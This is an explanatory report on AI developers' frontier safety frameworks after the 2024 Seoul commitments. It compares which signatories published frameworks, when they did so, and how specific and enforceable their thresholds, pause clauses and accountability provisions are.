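# Which AI Developers Adopted Frontier Safety Frameworks, and What Adoption Reveals

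## What is a frontier safety framework, and what did companies promise in Seoul?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. These policies come from frontier AI developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The risks are catastrophes, such as a model guiding an amateur through building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers on its own. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

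The first framework appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Their pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments from here on), is voluntary. A company that agreed to it is a signatory, and becomes a publisher only when it issues a framework.

### How a framework works

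Suppose a company called Alder trains a chatbot and has a framework that covers only biological weapons. Alder first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that will trigger stronger safeguards. The model reaches this threshold if it can guide someone with one undergraduate biology course through making a known pathogen, when textbooks and a search engine would not have been enough. To test this before each release, Alder asks forty biology students to plan the laboratory work for a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. Half use a search engine, and the other half use a version of the model that Alder has trained not to refuse. If the students with the model produce workable plans at twice the rate of the others, the model is over the threshold.

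Two sets of safeguards now apply. Filters block questions about pathogens, and staff watch for users who try to get around them. Alder also secures the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because a thief who copied the file could run the model without the filters. Under the pause clause, Alder does not release the model if the filters fail, and if it cannot secure the weights, it stops training anything more capable until it can. Alder names its head of safety as the decision-maker and lets its board overrule her.

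A framework is thin if it makes few specific, checkable commitments. If Alder's framework said "significantly more often" instead of "twice the rate", nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. Without a named decision-maker, there would be nobody to hold to account.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares real frameworks and lists nine elements that recur. Alder's framework has eight of them: capability thresholds, security for the weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full ability, a schedule for those tests, and accountability. It lacks only a procedure for revising the framework. This omission matters because a developer that can rewrite a threshold in the week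 a model reaches it has made only a weak commitment.

### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023, and it credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a developer should state: which observations would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models, which protections it needs before then, how it will catch the warning signs in time, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can verify that it keeps its promises.

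Part of the frameworks' appeal was political. METR argued that people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought the worry premature could both accept a rule that stops development only if tests find danger. The argument depends heavily on the tests, and METR conceded that the science behind them was very new. It also saw that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones carried on. It therefore allowed that, in some scenarios, a developer might continue if it judged its rivals' risks unacceptable, had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. A month after publication, METR revised the page because readers feared it was offering frameworks as a replacement for law. METR wrote that it was not doing so and that it expected voluntary commitments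 to be insufficient.

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, was the first company to adopt such a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September and defined catastrophic harm as harm directly caused by a model, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy ranks models by AI Safety Level, a system loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, which meant that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but these were too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to replicate itself unaided.

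Anthropic promised to test for level 3 every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold early, with a sixfold margin, so that a model could not pass the actual danger threshold between two tests. If a model reached the warning threshold before the level 3 protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training. A designated officer would report to the board every quarter, and only the board could approve changes to the policy. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so before it trained a level 3 model. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) hoped that other developers would adopt the scheme and start a "race to the top".

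Governments took up the idea within weeks. Ahead of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). A companion paper, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), listed nine practices that developers could adopt but were not required to. One of them, responsible capability scaling, is essentially a frontier safety framework, in which a developer sets thresholds in advance, specifies safeguards for each and prepares to pause. Officials suggested making the thresholds concrete enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, and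 they included independent audits as an option.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which covered four risk areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in every area, both with and without safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model had to be graded medium or below in every area to be released to users, and high or below to be developed further. The chief executive or a delegate would make these decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board could reverse them.

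Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that the company would identify how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to contribute to that harm. "Early warning" tests would alert the company before a model reached that level. The company would then apply a mitigation plan that weighed benefits against risks, which is a looser approach than Anthropic's pause. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully in operation by early 2025.

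### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the summit, "secured" the pledge from the sixteen companies, according to the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The British government described the companies as the most significant AI companies in the world but gave no criteria for the choice.

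The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. In the five paragraphs under Outcome 1, companies promise to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Under Outcome 2, they promise to be accountable by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the Outcome 1 promises. Under Outcome 3, they promise to be transparent with outsiders, including governments.

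The main commitments are in paragraphs II and IV of Outcome 1. Under paragraph II, companies commit to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. They also commit to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, explain how they set it, and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. Under paragraph IV, a company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

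As written, this promise is strong because it covers development as well as release. A company that followed it literally would have to abandon a model it had already spent heavily on, even if it never planned to sell it.

In the preamble, signatories promised to show how they had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, in France. That summit took place in Paris in the week after 4 February 2025 (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025), so companies without a framework had a little under nine months to write one. The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, such as hiring people to attack their own models, protecting unreleased weights from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

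### What each company decides for itself

The text leaves nearly all the specifics to each company. It refers to "severe risks" without listing which risks a framework must cover. Companies may base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which it is used, or other factors. The only condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold, but the text does not specify who should be able to assess this. Governments had no shared thresholds either, though 27 countries agreed at the close of the summit to develop them (UK government, 2024).

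The company also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough, consulting its home government on thresholds "as appropriate". It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It may change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly. Signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework. A company could apparently meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders are involved. Seven months earlier, the British government had included independent audits among the options it set out.

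The commitments also leave a gap because they cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A signatory that had fallen behind its rivals could argue that it had no such model and therefore little to put in a framework.

The Seoul commitments include no monitoring body, no complaints procedure and no penalty for a missed deadline, an empty framework or a broken promise to halt. Companies reported on themselves. For instance, OpenAI (2025) issued its own update on how it was meeting its Bletchley and Seoul pledges a few days before the Paris summit. There was already some reason to doubt that promises alone would be enough. Computer Weekly (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release had not yet done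 so. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, welcomed the pledge in the UK government press release but thought that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

### Why adoption may be informative

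Even a pledge that constrains companies this weakly can be useful evidence about them. Where a law obliges every developer to publish a framework, publication reveals little about any one of them, because careless developers have to comply too. Under a voluntary pledge, companies choose whether to join, so their choices can reveal more. Signing in Seoul took almost no effort, but a specific threshold takes staff time to write, gives critics something to hold the company to, and may one day force it to withhold a product. So the timing and detail of a framework are probably more informative than the signature. METR hoped that adoption would be a reliable signal of a developer's readiness to stop, and Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge individual companies. But a careless company might join for the cover that membership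 gives, as researchers have suspected of heavy polluters in voluntary environmental programs, and a company might stay out simply because it has no model near the frontier. A good framework from a signatory also doesn't prove that the pledge produced it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs months before the summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before Seoul, when it presumably knew what it was about to sign, so the pledge's influence there is harder to judge.

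## Who signed, who published, and when?

By March 2025, within weeks of the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. The count was still twelve in December 2025, so most signatories either published around the deadline or did not publish at all.

### Two rounds of signatures

The UK government published the first sixteen names on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine American companies, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. In its announcement, the government emphasised that Chinese and Emirati companies had joined. The Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework two years later.

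The other four names appeared on 7 February 2025, when the British government updated the list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. They may have agreed to the commitments somewhat earlier, since 7 February is only when the government disclosed their names. But the Paris summit opened three days later, so the deadline can hardly have meant much to a company that had just joined, and it is fairer to judge these four by what they did afterwards. NVIDIA and Magic had frameworks by March 2025, while MiniMax and 01.AI still had none that December.

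### The roster

METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve signatories that have published a framework and six that have not, with IBM and Samsung as borderline cases. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk, also counted twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They refer readers to METR's list, so their count is not really an independent check on it. They also describe all twelve frameworks as following the Seoul summit, though three came out before it.

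Exact first publication dates are available for only some of the companies. The dates for Meta and Microsoft come from a copy of METR's index in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Six others had published frameworks by March 2025, when METR (2025) included them in its comparison, but no firmer date is available.

The evidence on where companies stand now is also uneven. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine leading developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence collected until 3 June 2026. Most of the smaller signatories are not among the nine, and for them the latest count is METR's from December 2025.

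| Signatory | Country | Named as signatory | Title of framework | First published | Latest status on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | USA | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, 2026 |
| OpenAI | USA | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Version 2 of April 2025, still current in June 2026 |
| Google | USA | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | 17 May 2024 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
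| Meta | USA | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026, with the new title Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| Microsoft | USA | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Published, December 2025 |
| Amazon | USA | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Published, December 2025 |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | Published, December 2025 |
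| G42 | UAE | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Published, December 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Published, December 2025 |
| Magic | USA | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Published, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | USA | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Published, December 2025 |
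| xAI | USA | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, final version 20 August 2025 | August 2025 version, still current in June 2026 |
| IBM | USA | May 2024 | None for severe risks | – | Summary of existing governance practices, December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | None for severe risks | – | Framework for on-device AI, December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None | – | No framework, June 2026 |
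| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None | – | No framework, June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | USA | May 2024 | None | – | No framework, December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | May 2024 | None | – | No framework, December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None | – | No framework, December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None | – | No framework, December 2025 |

Nine of the eleven American signatories have published frameworks, as has the one Canadian signatory. South Korea and the Emirates each have two signatories, one of which has published. The three Chinese signatories and the one French signatory have not. With so few signatories outside the United States, these differences may have less to do with nationality than with company size or closeness to the frontier.

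Every company that METR lists as having published a framework is also a signatory, though this may be because companies already inclined to publish were the most willing to sign.

### Early, on time, or not at all

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks early, before the Seoul summit. Meta and Microsoft narrowly met the deadline, the Paris summit, which took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Meta published a week before the summit opened and Microsoft two days before. The deadline probably determined when these two companies published, even if they would eventually have done so without one.

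The best evidence on timing for four more of the original signatories (Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver) is indirect and comes from the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card on the first sixteen signatories. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, used 10 February as the deadline and announced the results on 19 February. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled the whole pledge. ITU divides the sixteen into six that met the commitments in full, four that met them in part and six that fell short.

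These numbers fit METR's list, which includes ten of the original sixteen signatories as publishers, the same number as the six full and four partial passes combined. The other six are IBM, Samsung, Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute. If the groups are the same, all ten publishers had issued something by 19 February, and Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver were on time or at most nine days late. The matching totals suggest that the groups are the same but don't prove it. For example, the Midas Project could have given IBM some credit for its summary and failed a company that did have a framework.

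The tracker also measured more than punctuality. Meta had published before the deadline, but the Midas Project still counted it among the ten failures because it judged that Meta had not done everything it promised. So it can be true both that only six of the sixteen companies met the commitments and that ten published a framework more or less on time. The count of six depends heavily on one watchdog's reading of the text, while the count of ten requires only that a document exists.

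After March 2025 the list of publishers stopped growing. METR's count that December listed the same twelve companies, and when the Future of Life Institute checked Mistral and Z.ai again in June 2026, neither had published. The pledge seems to have had little influence on companies once they had missed its deadline. There was no new deadline, and nobody had the power to set one.

The companies that had already published kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy most often, with nine versions in METR's index, five of them from 2026. Google DeepMind had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, and Meta had rewritten its framework under a new title. The date of first publication therefore shows when a company first accepted the idea of a framework, but little about the text it follows today.

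### xAI's two dates

xAI is the only company whose place in this sequence is seriously in doubt. It issued a draft in February 2025, and METR's comparison that March lists the document as "xAI's (Draft) Risk Management Framework". The version without that label is dated 20 August 2025. (xAI has since changed its name and become part of SpaceX, but the sources on its framework mostly use the old name.)

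xAI published a draft framework at about the deadline and its final version six months late. No company on the roster was clearly late unless only xAI's final version counts, in which case xAI was the only one.

xAI's draft arguably counts as a published framework. It was public, so outsiders could read and criticise it, and the Seoul commitments did not require a framework to be final. OpenAI had also labelled its first framework a beta, and METR's index dates that framework to December 2023 without qualification. But a company that calls a policy a draft leaves open whether it will follow it. The signatories had promised to publish a framework showing how they had met the commitments, and a proposal for how a company might meet them later doesn't quite do that. The Midas Project did not give xAI full marks in February.

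xAI disclosed its thinking in February and adopted a policy in August. Since a framework is useful mainly as a commitment, August seems the better date for judging whether xAI kept its promise. But that date makes xAI the only late publisher, so in any test of whether late publishers are worse than punctual ones, anything peculiar to xAI will look like an effect of lateness.

### What counts as a framework

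METR does not count IBM or Samsung as publishers, though a more generous reader could, since both have published documents about AI safety. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not produce a framework for severe risks. Samsung published an AI safety framework, but it covers on-device AI, which runs on a phone or another appliance instead of in a data centre. These models have to be small, so the Seoul commitments were probably not written for them.

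METR's decision follows from the pledge, in which companies promised a framework focused on severe risks. If a general statement about responsible AI were enough, nearly every large technology company would have qualified before the summit. But the same test raises doubts about two of the twelve companies that METR does count, Cohere and NVIDIA. METR notes that their frameworks stress the risks of particular uses and do not focus solely on catastrophes. This matters little for NVIDIA, whose framework also covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere's framework is more doubtful, because the dangers METR found listed in it include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are serious but mostly not the kind of catastrophe that frameworks exist to prevent.

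The adoption rate changes a good deal with these decisions:

| Way of counting | Publishers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept IBM's and Samsung's documents as frameworks | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Leave IBM and Samsung out of the calculation | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Follow METR | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Follow METR, but drop Cohere | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Follow METR, but drop Cohere and NVIDIA | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Require capability thresholds | 9 of 20 | 45% |
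| Consider only signatories with no framework when the Seoul summit opened | at least 9 of 17 | at least 53% |

METR's 60% is a sensible headline figure because it uses one public list and stays close to the wording of the pledge. The figure would be lower if a framework needed more than a title and a general concern with severe risk to count. Capability thresholds are central to what the signatories promised in Seoul, but METR found them in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and not in Naver's, Cohere's or NVIDIA's.

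The last row of the table is the most useful for judging the pledge rather than the companies. It leaves out the three early publishers, whose frameworks the Seoul commitments can hardly have prompted. Of the other seventeen companies, nine later appeared on METR's list. Some of the nine might have published without the pledge, and Magic or NVIDIA may have published before signing it. So the commitments probably prompted at most a little over half of the seventeen to publish, unless some of the remaining companies have published since METR's last count.

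### The signatories without a framework

Mistral is the most important of the companies that signed but did not publish a framework. It is Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models and one of the original sixteen signatories, so it has had as long as any company to publish. It has not directly explained why it promised a framework and did not produce one. The closest it has come is a set of remarks by its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, in a CNBC interview, which *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Mensch said that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for the negligence of some of Mistral's competitors. He also said that companies needed systems to contain AI agents, and that Mistral supplies its business customers with systems to monitor theirs. These remarks suggest that he sees safety as a matter of engineering and of controls at the customer's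 end.

Mistral also can't easily argue that it has no frontier model for the Seoul commitments to cover. In the same interview, Mensch called the American developers' lead "not extremely large" and said he expected his next model to narrow it considerably. A week later, Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that it said ranked among the top five in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity ability. One test in that index requires the model to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral reported a score of 82%, the highest of any model.

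The test does not show that Mistral's model is more capable than several leading closed models, which scored near zero because they refused to do the task. Mistral considers its model's willingness to do the task an advantage, since people who defend software often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. It also planned to release the weights at the end of October, after cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities had tried to break the model or misuse it. That is a substantial precaution, but a framework would also state in advance what result would stop the release. This is especially valuable with open weights, because a developer cannot recall them once thousands of people have copied them.

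Z.ai has been more forthcoming. It was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, where it confirmed that it had no published framework. The survey had no question about the reason, but it did have one about whether companies had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, safe and under control. Z.ai replied in both 2025 and 2026 that it had such a plan internally. Asked why it had not published the plan, it said in 2025 that it preferred not to because its models had not yet reached that level (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and in 2026 that the field was developing fast and many uncertainties remained.

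Neither reason would apply well to a framework. A framework is meant to be in place before a model has the dangerous ability, so the absence of that ability is no reason to wait. Uncertainty is a better reason, but every developer that publishes a framework faces it, and the Seoul commitments allow developers to revise their frameworks.

Z.ai's other answers suggest that a company can have safeguards without publishing a framework. It reported that it could withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported a formal emergency plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. As reported, these measures go further than some published frameworks. However, Z.ai reported them by ticking options on a questionnaire. Without a public document, outsiders do not know what the threshold is or who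 the commander reports to, and they would have nothing to compare with Z.ai's conduct in an emergency.

METR records only that Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI agreed to publish a safety framework and had not done so. The four didn't necessarily make the same decision, since some of them may no longer be competing at the frontier.

### Developers that never signed

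The Seoul list also omits DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of China's best-known developers. Mistral's launch material for Large 4 includes their models among its main rivals. Mistral commissioned a blind test in which professional annotators rated the quality of models' code from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first (4.22), followed by Mistral's model (3.74), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (3.60) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (3.59). Mistral chose the comparison, and it covers only coding, but of these four companies, only Anthropic is on METR's list of publishers.

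Companies missing from the list did not necessarily refuse to sign, since it isn't clear whom the British and South Korean governments approached. Chinese companies could evidently still sign after the summit if they and the governments wanted it, though, because MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

Several Chinese developers made a different pledge. China's AI Industry Alliance issued its own safety commitments in December 2024. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index cites a July 2025 version, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, and lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as signatories. Z.ai has also made the Seoul pledge. The first Chinese commitment is to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which resembles the Seoul promise to set thresholds. Despite its name, the July 2025 document is a shared pledge rather than a company's own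 framework, and the institute found no published framework from any of the three companies.

This may be partly because Chinese developers answer mainly to the state. Chinese rules already require them to remove unlawful content, retrain models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities, although the institute notes that these duties are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. Its expert reviewers criticized companies that do no more than follow the government's lead, describing complete deference to government guidance on highly advanced AI as "complete passivity". A regulator in Beijing may know much more than the public about DeepSeek's or Alibaba's precautions, but reports to a regulator do not let customers, researchers or foreign governments check whether a company has kept its word.

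## What do the frameworks commit companies to?

The twelve published frameworks differ widely in how much an outsider could check. Some companies name a dangerous ability, the safeguards it requires and the people who will decide, while others say little more than that they intend to manage risk well.

### What the twelve texts contain

In its December 2025 comparison, METR recorded which of nine common elements each framework had:

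| Element | What the company does | Frameworks | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | States levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | Explains how it will keep outsiders and its own staff from stealing the model | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | Describes measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse or monitoring its output | 12 | – |
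| Conditions for halting deployment | States when it will withhold or withdraw a model because safeguards fall short | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | States when it will stop training or improving a model | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | Tries to bring out everything a model can do in tests, for instance by removing its refusals or giving it tools | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
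| Evaluation frequency | States when and how often it will test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | Assigns responsibility for carrying out the policy, or arranges checks on it | 12 | – |
| Updates | Expects to revise the policy, and may explain how | 12 | – |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and NVIDIA's five each, and Cohere's four.

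Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, is the rarest element in the frameworks. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will look harmless in a test until someone finds a way around the refusals. A company that tests its model only with the refusals in place could follow every other rule in its framework and never notice that the model had crossed a threshold.

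These counts make the weaker frameworks look stronger than they are, because METR records whether an element is present, not how much it requires. METR credits all twelve companies with accountability. For Anthropic, it cites a named officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. For Cohere, it cites the chief executive's delegation of safety decisions to the chief scientist, and documentation for customers. METR also credits NVIDIA with conditions for halting development because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", although that phrase doesn't specify what would make a pause necessary.

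METR's counts also use older versions of Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks, which both companies rewrote in 2026. METR gave feedback on Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* while Amazon was developing it, so it isn't a wholly detached observer.

### One dangerous model under five frameworks

The frameworks can be compared by what they commit companies to do if tests show that a new model gives novices real help towards a biological weapon. This is a fair case to use because eleven of the twelve companies, all but Cohere, list biological or chemical weapons among the risks they cover.

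The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on METR's index took effect in July 2026, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from April 2026. For Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere, the comparison below uses the passages METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company | Who decides on release | What the company promises to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
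| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the Chief AI Officer supervises | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Information about its safety evaluation, in the model's documentation |
| NVIDIA | No named person, though risk teams may intervene in launch decisions | No specific report among the commitments METR quotes |
| Cohere | The chief scientist | Model documentation, including evaluation results and limitations |

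A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. For such a model, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ones. These include filters, controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters, bounties for reporting ways around them, and security for the model's weights. The promise is fairly firm because it sets a specific minimum for the filters, which must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

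Anthropic also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry: a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and falling short would not by itself oblige it to stop. Its promises to delay development cover only "highly capable" models, defined as those that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If a model were dangerous only in biology, Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause.

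The same definition limits outside scrutiny. Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. In the biological case, a review would happen only if Anthropic volunteered one or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, requested one. As an internal check, though, at least 200 employees must receive the final report without redactions.

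Meta would probably rate the model "high" risk, the rating it gives models whose release could "substantially contribute" to one of its threat scenarios. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills becomes able to carry out complex biological work. Meta could then release the model only after adding safeguards and confirming that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

Unusually, Meta gives numbers for how often its models should refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse to share information that could support biological weapons development, Meta would want refusals or safe answers at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under a typical set of attacks on the safeguards. A model could therefore answer 20% of requests unsafely without any attack and still pass. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them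 for riskier models. xAI, whose framework has fewer of METR's elements, will tolerate answers to less than 5% of restricted biology and chemistry queries. The companies use different questions, so we can't tell from these figures whose model would be safer, but they show that a detailed framework can set a lenient standard.

Meta's wording is weaker for the most dangerous models. Meta rates a model "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, and promises to protect the weights of such a model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition to security for models rated "high".

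Amazon makes the plainest promise of the five. If its safeguards cannot adequately reduce the risk, Amazon says "we will not deploy the model" until it has better ones. But the threshold is high, since the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from very low to moderate might not meet it. Amazon also does not promise to stop development, so it could keep improving a model it considered too dangerous to release.

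NVIDIA lists biological weapons as a risk but doesn't say how much help a model would have to give novices to trigger a response. It assesses risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Once a model shows frontier capabilities, NVIDIA will "initially restrict access" to the weights so that only essential staff have it, and will limit customers' ability to retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. An outsider couldn't tell from these promises whether NVIDIA had to withhold the model in our example.

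Cohere's general measures against unsafe outputs, such as blocklists, filters and human review, might well catch some of the dangerous questions. However, its chief scientist decides whether a product is ready based on "multi-faceted evaluations and testing", and Cohere doesn't say what result would count as a failure. It could apparently release the model without breaking any specific promise.

### How wording changes the force of a promise

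Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. xAI, for example, says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it determines that letting the system run would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event". So xAI has not promised to shut down a system even after concluding that it makes a catastrophe more likely. The wording may just reflect legal caution, and xAI might well act at once. But if a company says only that it may act, outsiders can't accuse it of breaking a promise when it doesn't.

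Firm wording does not constrain a company much if the condition attached to it is vague. Microsoft "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". This goes further than Amazon's commitment because it covers development as well as release, but Microsoft's own executives judge what is sufficient. OpenAI similarly commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and its leadership can accept whatever risk remains.

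Magic made a promise that is much easier to check. If its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, before it has a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic "will halt further model development" until those tests are ready. Anyone with access to the model could run LiveCodeBench and see whether the condition applied. But programming skill is only a rough proxy for danger, and Magic can raise the threshold with its board's approval.

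Companies can also weaken a rule by presenting it as an example. Google DeepMind will consider the risk from a model past one of its thresholds acceptable "if, for example," it has applied the recommended security or otherwise judges its security adequate, which leaves room for other grounds for accepting the risk. OpenAI's rule for models at its highest level, "Critical," is firmer. It must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI expects to update its framework before any model reaches that level, so the rule may change before it applies.

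### Measuring danger against what rivals have released

Several of the biological thresholds that METR quotes depend on how much a model adds to the help people could get from other resources. Whether a model meets one of these thresholds therefore depends heavily on whether those resources include other companies' models.

Suppose several developers treat a model as dangerous if it raises novices' success rate at a key laboratory task by at least 15 percentage points. With a search engine alone, 10% of novices succeed. Three companies then release models in turn, raising the rate to 20%, 30% and 40%. If each company compares its model with the best tool already available, each model adds only ten points and none reaches the threshold, although the success rate has quadrupled. If they all compare with the search engine, the second and third models exceed the threshold. Stelling and colleagues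 warn that this kind of collective weakening could follow when companies measure risk against competitors.

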